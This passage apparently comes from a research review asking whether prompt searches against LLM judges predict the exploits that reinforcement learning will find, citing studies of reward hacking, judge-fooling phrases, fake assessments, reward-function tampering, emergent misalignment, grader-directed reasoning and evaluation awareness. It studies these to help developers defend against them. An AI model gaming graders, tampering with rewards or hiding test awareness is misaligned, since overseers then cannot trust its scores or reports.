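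Ranking samples by score is about the weakest form of optimization, yet here it exposed what training would amplify. It does require enough samples. An output that occurs once in 10,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000, while a long training run may sample it many times. The result also may not carry over directly to LLM judges, which score text differently from a distillation teacher.

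Exploits first found in training have also fooled judges outside it. The stock phrases that misled GPT-4o and Claude 4 in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* came from a training run against a different judge. That run had collapsed, and the policy had learned to write little more than the opening of a solution because the judge accepted it as correct. One line in a prompt would be enough to reproduce this exploit, but a prompt search might not have found that line, since it would have had to try an answer with no content.

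In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used a search to generate training data. They had models attempt a task repeatedly within one conversation, showing them the reward for each attempt and letting them reflect on it before the next. With no change to their weights, models including GPT-4o found ways to cheat that they rarely or never used on a first attempt. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on high-reward outputs from such conversations. This seemed to make it more likely to learn to cheat than ordinary training on high-reward outputs did, and in some cases the model edited its own reward function. The models cheated by tampering with files, not by exploiting a judge's preferences. Still, the result suggests that a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on the best outputs of an optimized prompt could train in an exploit that the original model would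 almost never have sampled.

Two training runs may also find different exploits. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares chat models that reason before they answer with models that answer directly. After reinforcement learning, the direct models exploited surface features such as bullet lists, while the reasoning models used subtler behaviour such as engagement bait, meaning text written to keep the user responding. A prompt search that found the bullet lists would have predicted the direct models' exploits well but the reasoning models' badly. So when a prompt search and a training run find different exploits, the cause might be the starting model or luck, not the difference between searching over prompts and training weights.

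### Do the same evaluators fail?

A company choosing between judges needs to know whether the judge that looks worst in an inexpensive test will also turn out worst in training, and a list of exploits isn't enough to determine that. Gao and colleagues give some reason for hope, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much alike once they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Other researchers have tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the results of optimizing against it.

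*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of several answers. Scores on it correlated strongly with how well the reward models did when used for best-of-n, but less strongly with how well they did in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In PPO, a reward model with a high score could still produce a poor policy if it had been built on a different base model from the one being trained. Perhaps such a reward model is less reliable on the new kinds of output that training produces.

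Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) developed Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They tuned copies of one chat model against different reward models and had people vote on the results in blind comparisons. The reward models' accuracy at predicting human preferences was a fairly good guide to which tuned models people liked. But they tuned with DPO on a fixed set of outputs ranked by the reward model, so the policy had little opportunity to find new exploits as it changed. The result is therefore less informative about a long reinforcement learning run.

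*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of optimized policies. Tests predicted overoptimization better when they compared each good answer with many bad ones, drew the answers from a variety of models and kept the good and bad answers similar in everything except correctness. However, the designs that tracked overoptimization most closely were worse at predicting some measures of the final policy's performance, so a judge that resists exploitation won't necessarily produce the best policy.

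These benchmarks all use fixed sets of answers, so they do not measure how easily a search can game an evaluator. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, against simple edits, an automated search for misleading text, and reinforcement learning. The search used the evaluator's gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution.

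The search raised the average score that Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens also worked on problems that the search had not used. The average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 with Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model it fell from 0.66 to 0.44, so a company that relied on this test would have chosen Qwen's model.

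Both families failed under reinforcement learning. Policies trained on competition problems earned rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Those trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning, while those trained against Qwen avoided mistakes by writing very little and leaving out substance.

The search may have missed this because Qwen's model gives a whole solution the score of its weakest step. Adding text to a flawed solution cannot remove the flawed step, and it may create another one. But a policy in training can write fewer steps. Suppose each step independently has a 90% chance of looking sound to the evaluator. A solution with ten steps then passes about 35% of the time, and a solution with one step passes 90% of the time. The search could not find this exploit because it could only add tokens. A prompt search could have found it easily with an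 instruction to keep the solution as short as possible.

The simple edits were also misleading. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the reward gained in training to stylistic shortcuts, yet rephrasing or padding a solution changed either family's scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically dropped by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly stayed high. That result was a hint, because an evaluator that does not check whether a solution answers the question might well accept one that says almost nothing.

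The policy in this experiment had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were very hard for it, so exploiting the evaluator was probably the easiest way to earn more reward. A stronger policy might have earned some of its reward by solving problems correctly. But ranking the evaluators by their resistance to prompt search did not predict that even the most resistant one would fail in training.

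### The missing experiment

To answer this question for LLM judges, researchers would need to game several judges with a prompt search and then train a policy against each one. Nobody appears to have published such a study. SocioHack varies the optimizer but uses one scoring model throughout. Biddulph and Carroll used a real prompt search, but on three different tasks with one planted flaw each, so there is no ranking of judges to compare between search and training. Tiwari and colleagues varied the evaluator, but they tested only three and searched for strings of tokens rather than instructions.

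Such a study would need more judges than most training experiments include. Five judges can be ranked in 120 ways, so the rankings from the prompt search and the training runs would match exactly, or differ only by one swap between neighbours, one time in 24 by chance. With ten judges, a rank correlation of about 0.56 would be equally unlikely by chance, so the study could detect a much weaker relationship.

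The researchers would also have to record which exploits each method found, by reading outputs from both and sorting them into the same categories. The two methods could rank the judges identically while exploiting different flaws in each judge, and a company that fixed only the flaws that prompt search found would then gain little protection in training. Each judge would also need several searches and several training runs. Su's formatting exploit appeared in only one of 16 runs, so with a single run per judge, the worst judge could easily look like the safest.

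## What can a prompt search miss or understate?

If a company's prompt search finds no exploit, how confident it can be that its judge is safe to train against depends partly on how many outputs someone has checked. Suppose the tax company samples 10,000 explanations from the chatbot it plans to train, and readers examine all of them and find no exploit. If exploits occur at a rate p, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^10000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

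Training samples far more outputs than a prompt search does. A run of 1,200 steps with 1,024 rollouts each produces about 1.23 million explanations. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, about 370 of them would contain the exploit even if training never made it more common, and the first would appear after about three steps on average.

That is the highest rate consistent with the clean sample, and the true rate may be zero. But the sample would probably miss much rarer exploits. If one explanation in a million contains an exploit, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one, while the training run has a 71% chance. To be 95% confident that the run would meet fewer than one exploit on average, the company would need about 3.7 million clean explanations, three times as many as the run produces.

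The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that the policy does not change, and that readers recognize any exploit they see. The samples can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 explanations are 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and the exploit is possible on only one question in a thousand, where it appears 30% of the time. The average rate is again 3 in 10,000, but the chance of a clean sample is now about 90%, because the company has probably not asked any of the vulnerable questions.

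A prompt search doesn't give even this bound, because its rollouts aren't a sample of what the original chatbot would write. They come from many different prompts, each revised in light of earlier scores. But if some instruction elicits an exploit, a search can find it in a few hundred rollouts, even when plain sampling would miss it in a million.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

A model that has never produced an exploit may still give it a measurable probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict what will happen with many more queries than they test. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's output shows a specified behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line at the top end:

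ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Under this assumption, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the probability p of producing the exploit is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 tax questions and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the probability reaches about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 questions (−ln p = 6.1) and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 (−ln p = 4.1).

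Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Across a wider set of tests, their forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But their method fits a line to only ten points, and the trend may not stay linear beyond the data. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

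To use this forecast for training, the company has to name the exploit in advance. The forecast also assumes that the model stays the same as it answers more questions, whereas training changes it. Such a forecast could still help estimate how often a known exploit would appear in the first few training steps, before the updates have changed the model much.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried another way of measuring rare exploits, called importance sampling, while fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20b on solutions that cheat at coding problems. The researchers began the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then weighted each resulting exploit by how likely the model was to write that text on its own. At the first checkpoint, importance sampling put the exploit rate at 3 in a billion, while direct sampling put it at about 3 in 10,000.

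The estimate was so low because the openings contained reasoning about how to cheat, which early exploits mostly lacked. Of 56 exploits sampled at a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that passed unfairly. Later in fine-tuning, deliberate cheating became the norm and the estimates came much closer to the true rate. A prompt search that mainly tries instructions to please the judge could similarly miss exploits that begin as accidents.

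The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level because it correctly separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test, because it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The test also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether the trend would give a warning during reinforcement learning.

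### How training turns a rare success into a habit

GRPO compares the outputs written for one question, usually by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the tax chatbot writes 16 explanations of one rule, and the judge gives fifteen of them 7.0 and a padded one 7.2. The padded explanation then gets a weight of about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The padded one would get the same weight if the judge had given it 9.0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. In practice the other scores would vary too, which would reduce the effect of a 0.2-point preference. But when the other scores are nearly tied, even a slight preference can dominate the update.

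Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post on an AI company's research blog, describes this amplification in a simple setting. The researchers asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for including a particular word, without telling it which. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and in half after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday", which has little to do with ancient forests, started at 0.16%. It had reached 48% and was still rising when the run ended at step 100.

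Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe goes further than the data. The run produced 12,800 stories, so "Tuesday" would have appeared in about 20 of them without any training. An exploit with a rate of one in a million would probably not have appeared, so training could not have reinforced it. The three lowest starting rates are also rough, since they match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

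The rate at which a model cheats before training becomes a worse guide when other parts of the training change. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters were trained on programming problems with tests they could cheat. They noted the step when at least half of the outputs first cheated. A model that cheated more often before training could take much longer to reach that point. Sampling more programs per problem could make a model reach it sooner, presumably because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up. Starting with easy problems could have the same effect, perhaps because honest successes then become scarce late in the run.

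In one of the two environments, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the problem. Among the programs that did this, faulty attempts at a real solution were common at the start, and programs that just listed the expected outputs were much rarer. The listing programs eventually took over during training. A developer who had ranked the flaws by how often they appeared in an initial sample would have put listing the outputs near the bottom.

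Deng and colleagues could still predict when cheating would take over. They built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, cheat on or fail each problem, and how a reward on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the timing in the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Using five actual runs of the larger model to predict the timing of five repeats gave an error of 23.5%, so chance affects the timing considerably. The simulator also helped them choose four problem orders in which cheating took over 96.6% later, on average, than in four standard ones.

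The simulator behind these forecasts learns from training runs, so a prompt search could not have supplied its data. The experiments also used known exploits that software could detect, but software can rarely detect when a model is exploiting an LLM judge's preferences.

Training doesn't always amplify cheating either. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used a different set of coding problems, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for ways to cheat. GPT-OSS models generalized cheating from one problem to another much more readily.

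### Why the damage can appear suddenly

Steady growth from a low starting rate looks sudden to anyone watching the average. Suppose an exploit starts in 3 of every 10,000 outputs, and each training step raises its odds by 10%. It appears in 5% of outputs at step 54, 50% at step 85, and 90% at step 108. A developer who reads 20 outputs at step 40, when the rate is about 1.3%, will probably see no exploits.

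An exploit can also spread faster during training when the model can hardly raise its reward by legitimate means. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model earned part of its reward for following visible writing rules and part for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. When the visible reward could improve gradually, "silver" took up to 77 steps to appear in half of the outputs. It took 47 steps when the rules were trivially easy, and 38 when the model had to satisfy all of them at once, which it almost never did. In both of these versions, nearly all the difference in reward between outputs came from the hidden word.

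A chatbot could reach the same position late in a run, after it has learned all it can from the judge. This might help explain the late jump in the runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues, though they did not test this explanation. A prompt search that stops while ordinary improvements are still available would miss such a change.

Sudden failures can also appear as the policy becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations, covering traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. The main experiments varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks lowered the true reward in five cases, abruptly in four of them.

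In one traffic simulation, the goal was a short average journey, but the reward was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a controlled car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car permanently on the slip road, so the motorway traffic moved faster but the stopped car never completed its journey. The smaller networks' results gave little indication that larger ones would do this.

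These agents were tiny by current standards and did not use language, and four of the nine rewards caused no such damage. The study still gives a reason not to run the prompt search on a weaker model and then train a stronger one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the same caution with a proof that, when a proxy reward is specified with limited information, an agent with sufficiently constrained abilities can do better than the status quo, while a sufficiently capable one brings about catastrophe. The proof shows that there can be a safe range of capability, but a developer can't use it to determine where a particular chatbot would leave that range.

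Evidence from language models is less direct. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks in 0.4 to 0.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 12 to 16%. Both models started from the same pretrained base, but R1-Zero was then trained only with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on supervised examples. The researchers point out that the two training pipelines also differ in other ways. The size of the gap suggests that a prompt search on the model before reinforcement learning could badly understate how often the trained model will look for exploits. Comparing two finished models can't show whether exploitation increased gradually or suddenly during training.

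### What an optimized prompt leaves out

Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can miss a behaviour by searching over the wrong kind of input. A prompt search can miss behaviours that no short instruction describes well. This limit may also explain some of the reward gap between GEPA and reinforcement learning. Suppose the tax judge slightly favours confident wording about deductions and cautious wording about inheritance. An instruction to "sound a little more confident about deductions" may make the chatbot overconfident and lower its score. Training can slightly shift thousands of word choices, in different directions for different questions, without anyone having to describe the pattern.

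An instruction may also reproduce an exploit without the other changes that training causes. After Prime Intellect trained the model to use "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" was 20 percentage points higher and the share containing "seven" 12 points higher, while crystals and lanterns became rarer. The model had apparently moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better. Training it to use "copper" had almost no such side effects. An instruction to mention Tuesday might have added the word without changing the rest of the story, but the researchers did not test this.

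The prompt search is least informative about an exploit the chatbot already uses. For example, "whisper" appeared in 84% of the forest stories before any training. If a judge overrated stories with that word, a prompt search could increase the share of stories containing it by at most 16 percentage points, and the winning prompt might never mention it. The overrated stories would also be part of the company's baseline for measuring improvement. Biddulph and Carroll's word-chain task had this problem until they reworded it.

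To find such exploits, the company also has to compare proxy and gold rewards for the original chatbot. If its advisers score the original explanations much lower than the judge does, something may be wrong even though the search never widened the gap.

### When exploitation spreads to other behaviour

Deleting a bad prompt restores the original chatbot, but a habit stored in the weights is harder to remove, and asking the model to stop may not work. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often a frontier model cheated on a task under different instructions (Rogero reprints the table). The model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use methods the task's designer had probably intended.

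Learning to game a judge in training may also affect behaviour that nobody rewarded. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A prompt search cannot reveal this effect because it does not change the model's weights and measures only performance on the task.

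Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the available hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack in most runs. The wider effects were much less consistent, and GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed. In one test, a trading assistant can expand its own role by inventing a rule violation by a human colleague. The most misaligned models from these runs invented a violation in up to 27% of trials, but their average across all the misalignment tests was only 4 to 6%.

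In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned. Misalignment also stayed low when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, even though the model cheated just as much. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from this method, so its effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

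Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this permission before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful for finding bugs. The model's responses then described cheating favourably and defended that view in debate. But after learning to cheat, the model became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A company therefore can't use a model's stated attitude to an exploit to predict how much learning that exploit will change the model.

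Other results suggest that reward hacking spreads beyond the training task, but only to a limited extent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more sabotage of oversight by a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to reward hack. But a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez found that models learned to cheat when just 1% of the solutions used for fine-tuning contained a hack. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of problem.

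All these studies concern coding tests, where cheating is easy to recognize. It is much less clear that a chatbot that learns to pad its tax explanations would go on to frame a colleague. The results with inoculation prompting suggest that how a model interprets a behaviour affects how far it generalizes, and a model probably attaches little meaning to adding headings. The invented rules and fake assessments that the Llama policy used against reasoning judges seem more worrying because they are closer to deception, but Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for exploitation of judges, not wider misalignment.

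### Models that reason about the grader

A model can learn different things that earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for clear explanations might learn to explain clearly, or it might learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. Chatbots that had learned one or the other would behave alike until the grader rewarded something other than clarity.

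The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tracks "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how its answer will be tested or graded. This reasoning became more common across successive versions in the model line that includes OpenAI's o3, and from early to late reinforcement learning. Those models rarely recognized a test of their preferences and then answered against what the grader was said to prefer. GPT-5.5 did so markedly more often, but only when the user's prompt stated the grader's preference. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

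If the tax company's trained policy reasoned in this way, it would be a different kind of optimizer from the one the prompt search tested. In the search, the reflecting model proposes exploits and the chatbot only follows instructions. A trained policy could work out what the judge is likely to reward on each question, and adapt when the rubric changes. The instructions that raised the score in the search would then cover only a small part of what the policy might do.

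Such a policy may also recognize when it is being tested. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models mentioned being tested more often after reinforcement learning. In one case, lengthening only the training stage with automatically checked rewards roughly doubled the rate of these mentions. Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes what models do. One study in the review found little effect on open models' benchmark behaviour, while another found that awareness of a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

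Reading a model's reasoning won't settle whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In the evaluations for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely said they might be under test, but the researchers think the models probably noticed sometimes without saying so.

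## When is a flaw found by prompt search a false alarm for training?

Suppose the tax company's prompt search finds a real flaw in the judge, and the company delays training for a month to rebuild the rubric. The company has wasted that month if training would never have exploited the flaw, or would not have made the exploit more common. This could happen because the chatbot would never write the exploiting text, the search had more help than training does, training uses a different judge, or other parts of the training set-up stop the exploit from increasing the total reward. These are all real possibilities, but they are less reassuring than they first look.

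### Text the chatbot would never write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In the paper on optimizing the score, Wahi points out that a model normally gives every possible passage some probability, so in theory it could produce any exploit. Many exploits are still out of reach in practice.

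Suppose a rating-inflating phrase like those of Raina and colleagues has four tokens, and the chatbot would choose each with a probability of one in 10,000, so the whole phrase has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. A training run of 1.23 million explanations, like the one in the previous section, would have to be repeated about 8 billion times to produce the phrase once on average. A stock opening such as "In simple terms," also has four tokens. If the first has a probability of 1% and each of the others 80%, the opening appears in 0.5% of explanations, or about 6,000 times in a single run.

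Some searches use a model's gradients to calculate which token change would raise the score fastest. They ignore fluency, so they can return strings that look random. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* mentions one such method, GCG, but says an optimizer like GEPA probably wouldn't produce such strings unless someone trained its language model to write them. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search could add 100 tokens. If a language model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in 10,000, it would write the whole string with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

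Even a fairly common output can be missing from a small group of samples. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that a model first solves on its tenth attempt. If GRPO samples only eight answers, all eight get zero reward and the question contributes nothing to the update.

Fluent text can be improbable too. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 30%, the sentence has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Training can reach fluent exploits more easily because thousands of differently worded sentences can have the same effect on the judge, whereas a random-looking string presumably has few substitutes. But training still can't reach some fluent exploits. For example, a prompt might tell the chatbot to end each explanation with a mock certificate of accuracy, which it would almost never write otherwise.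 The company therefore has to check how likely the exploit is under the prompt it will use in training. If it keeps the optimized prompt, or fine-tunes the chatbot on outputs written under that prompt, the exploit will be common from the start.

An improbable string can still be a useful warning if its first word raises the rating by itself. This is likely for phrases built up word by word, like those of Raina and colleagues. In the example, the first word alone would appear about 120 times in the training run, so training could make it more common and then come across the second word. Training could not find a string one word at a time like this if only the complete string raised the rating.

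A trained policy may also exploit the same flaw with more natural text. No chatbot would write Zheng and colleagues' forged form by chance, but Liu, Yu and colleagues' Llama policy learned to do something similar by adding fake outside assessments to its answers. Both exploits depend on the judge failing to separate the answer from the material around it. A company that dismissed the forged form as unrealistic would have missed that weakness.

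### Written comments for the search, a number for training

A prompt optimizer can often read the judge's comments as well as its score. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari) describes an optimizer that needs only a starting prompt and criteria in ordinary language. One LLM compares outputs and comments on them, and another uses those preferences and comments to revise the prompt.

Suppose the tax judge adds 0.2 points for the phrase "for the avoidance of doubt", which the chatbot uses in one explanation in 10,000. Ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of one point. A prompt optimizer could learn of this preference from a single comment, but training uses only the ratings. Only about 120 explanations in the run would contain the phrase, so their average rating would have a standard error of 0.09 points. Even across the whole run, the bonus would barely stand out from the noise.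 If the chatbot used the phrase in 1% of explanations, the standard error would fall to 0.009 points and the bonus would be obvious.

Prompt search may also encourage gaming more openly than training does. One of the optimized prompts in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* contained instructions for the chatbot on how to "maximize reward". In training, the prompt often contains only the task, and EleutherAI's Qwen models learned to cheat much more slowly without such encouragement.

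Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO and found that a search with written feedback can be very efficient. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, a small fraction of GRPO's budget. GEPA's largest lead was 19 points, on HotpotQA, but GRPO was six points ahead on AIME, which consists of competition maths problems.

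The two methods differ in more than their use of written feedback, so the feedback may not explain all of this. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version of GEPA that always revised its current best prompt instead of drawing from a varied pool, with the rest of the search unchanged. Its average gain on four tasks was 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for the full method, so the rule for choosing which prompt to revise accounted for about half of the gain.

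Two studies from 2026 simplified different parts of the search. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed the written feedback. A fixed model writes prompts after seeing a few randomly chosen examples of the task, and the search keeps the prompt that scores best on a validation set. In Chen's runs with GPT-4.1-mini, this method and GEPA both averaged 61.14 on six benchmarks, but the simpler search used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task, compared with 3,936 for GEPA. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, kept the feedback but replaced the pool with a single prompt that a teacher model revises repeatedly. They report results as good as GEPA's or better, with fewer rollouts and a larger advantage when the teacher is stronger. In interactive games, however, GRPO did better on some tasks less suited to prompt optimization.

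The methods tied overall in Chen's study, but their results differed between tasks. GEPA led by six points on HotpotQA, where the system has to retrieve documents in several steps. Giving the simpler search six times as many rollouts reduced the lead to 1.3 points with GPT-4.1-mini but didn't help with Qwen3-8B. Feedback may be useful on this task because it can show which step failed. But Chen notes that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of GEPA's other features, and the results come from single runs.

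A prompt search can also fail to find any improvement. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), Qwen3-8B earned a point whenever its response agreed with a human's response to the same message on whether to endorse the user's action. With a budget of about 8,000 scored responses, GEPA found no instruction that improved on the original.

None of these studies measured gaming. On a retrieval task, feedback usually identifies a real mistake, such as a missing document. An LLM judge's comments describe whatever affects its rating, including its biases, so they might speed up the discovery of exploits more than these benchmarks suggest. Testing this would require running the same search with and without the judge's comments and counting the exploits found. Until then, Chen's result is a reason not to dismiss an exploit just because the search used the judge's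 comments, since selection by score alone may well have found it too.

### A different judge in training

A flaw found by prompt search can be a false alarm if the grading changes before training. A company might run the search with a cheap judge and train against a better one, or keep the judge and change its instructions. A flaw in the scoring code disappears if training uses different code. Changing what the judge sees can also remove an exploit. For the word-chain task, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* suggests removing the model's comments on its own links before the judge reads the answer.

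In canonical RLAIF, a reward model replaces the judge during training, and it learns only those of the judge's preferences that appear in its training data. If an exploit appears in one output in 10,000, 100,000 pairs of outputs contain about 20 examples of it, perhaps too few for the reward model to learn from. The reward model is much more likely to pick up a preference for longer answers, because the two answers in almost every pair differ in length. It may also have flaws of its own that no search against the original judge would find.

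Experiments on transfer between judges have had mixed results. Raina and colleagues found phrases using FlanT5-xl and then tried them on GPT-3.5, where the shorter ones worked better. They suggest that longer phrases may begin to fit quirks of the judge used in the search. If so, as a search keeps refining an exploit against one judge, we learn less about other judges from its later refinements.

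Optimized prompts transfer fairly well between the models that follow them. Agrawal and colleagues report that prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1-mini itself. Chang and Chen also found that prompts transferred, especially within a model family. So if the company trains a different chatbot from the one it used in the search, the same instruction would probably produce the exploit there too. But this transfer doesn't show whether another judge would reward the exploit.

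Another judge often has the same flaw, as GPT-4.1 did when judging Liu, Yu and colleagues' Llama policy. Wahi warns that even a varied panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimization against the panel can expose these shared weaknesses.

If the company already has its training judge, it can have that judge score saved outputs with and without the exploit. If the exploit doesn't change the scores, it is a false alarm, at least until someone changes the judge again. The training judge may still reward a different version of the exploit.

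### Penalties, mixed rewards and early stopping

Training against the same judge may still leave an exploit with nothing to gain. Suppose an output with the exploit earns Δ more reward than an otherwise identical output without it. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of the exploit by

e^(Δ/β)

The phrase "for the avoidance of doubt" initially appears in one in 10,000 explanations and adds 0.2 points to the score. With a penalty of β = 0.1, training raises its odds by a factor of 7.4, and it appears in only 0.07% of explanations. With β = 0.02, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and it appears in 69%. If the company dismisses the phrase because the penalty is strong, it has to recheck the phrase whenever someone weakens the penalty to speed up learning.

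Real training may stop well short of this ideal result, especially if the policy rarely samples the exploit. But a KL penalty does not reliably prevent exploitation. It failed to do so in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, and it worked much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

A second reward can cancel the advantage more precisely. If a program deducts 0.3 points from any explanation over 300 words, padding that gains 0.2 points from the judge lowers the total reward once it pushes an explanation past that length. The company could also reject long explanations before the judge sees them. Wahi notes that such a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty on how far the policy moves. Both measures work only if the company knows about the flaw and can detect it. Adding a legitimate reward that doesn't target the flaw may only delay the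 exploit, as it did with Prime Intellect's hidden word.

Early stopping is most useful against exploits that take a long time to spread, such as the formatting habit that Su discovered. It does little against an exploit that is common at the first step of training. The company can't use the judge's scores to decide when to stop, so it needs a separate measure of quality that it hasn't used for optimization.

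### Findings that are likely to carry over

A company should take an exploit most seriously if it is fluent, already appears in ordinary samples, and works on many inputs and several judges.

Whether an exploit appears in ordinary samples is probably the most important of these, and fluency matters largely because fluent exploits are more likely to appear. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO raised the single-attempt success rate from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, mostly by making the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally. Training can make occasional exploits reliable in the same way. In simple policy-gradient training, if an exploit has probability p and earns Δ extra reward, the first update increases its log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p)Δ. The increase is about 95 times as large for an exploit that appears in 5% of answers and earns 0.2 points as for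 one that appears in 0.01% and earns a full point. GRPO's rescaling of rewards narrows this difference.

An optimized prompt may record lessons about particular cases, which makes it harder to judge whether an exploit works on many inputs. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a prompt that GEPA wrote for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and included lessons for five named tasks. One lesson listed exact strings that the task's checker looks for in a program's output. Those strings are useful for passing that checker, but they are little evidence of what a policy would learn from thousands of other tasks. If training repeats those five tasks many times, the policy could learn the strings as well.

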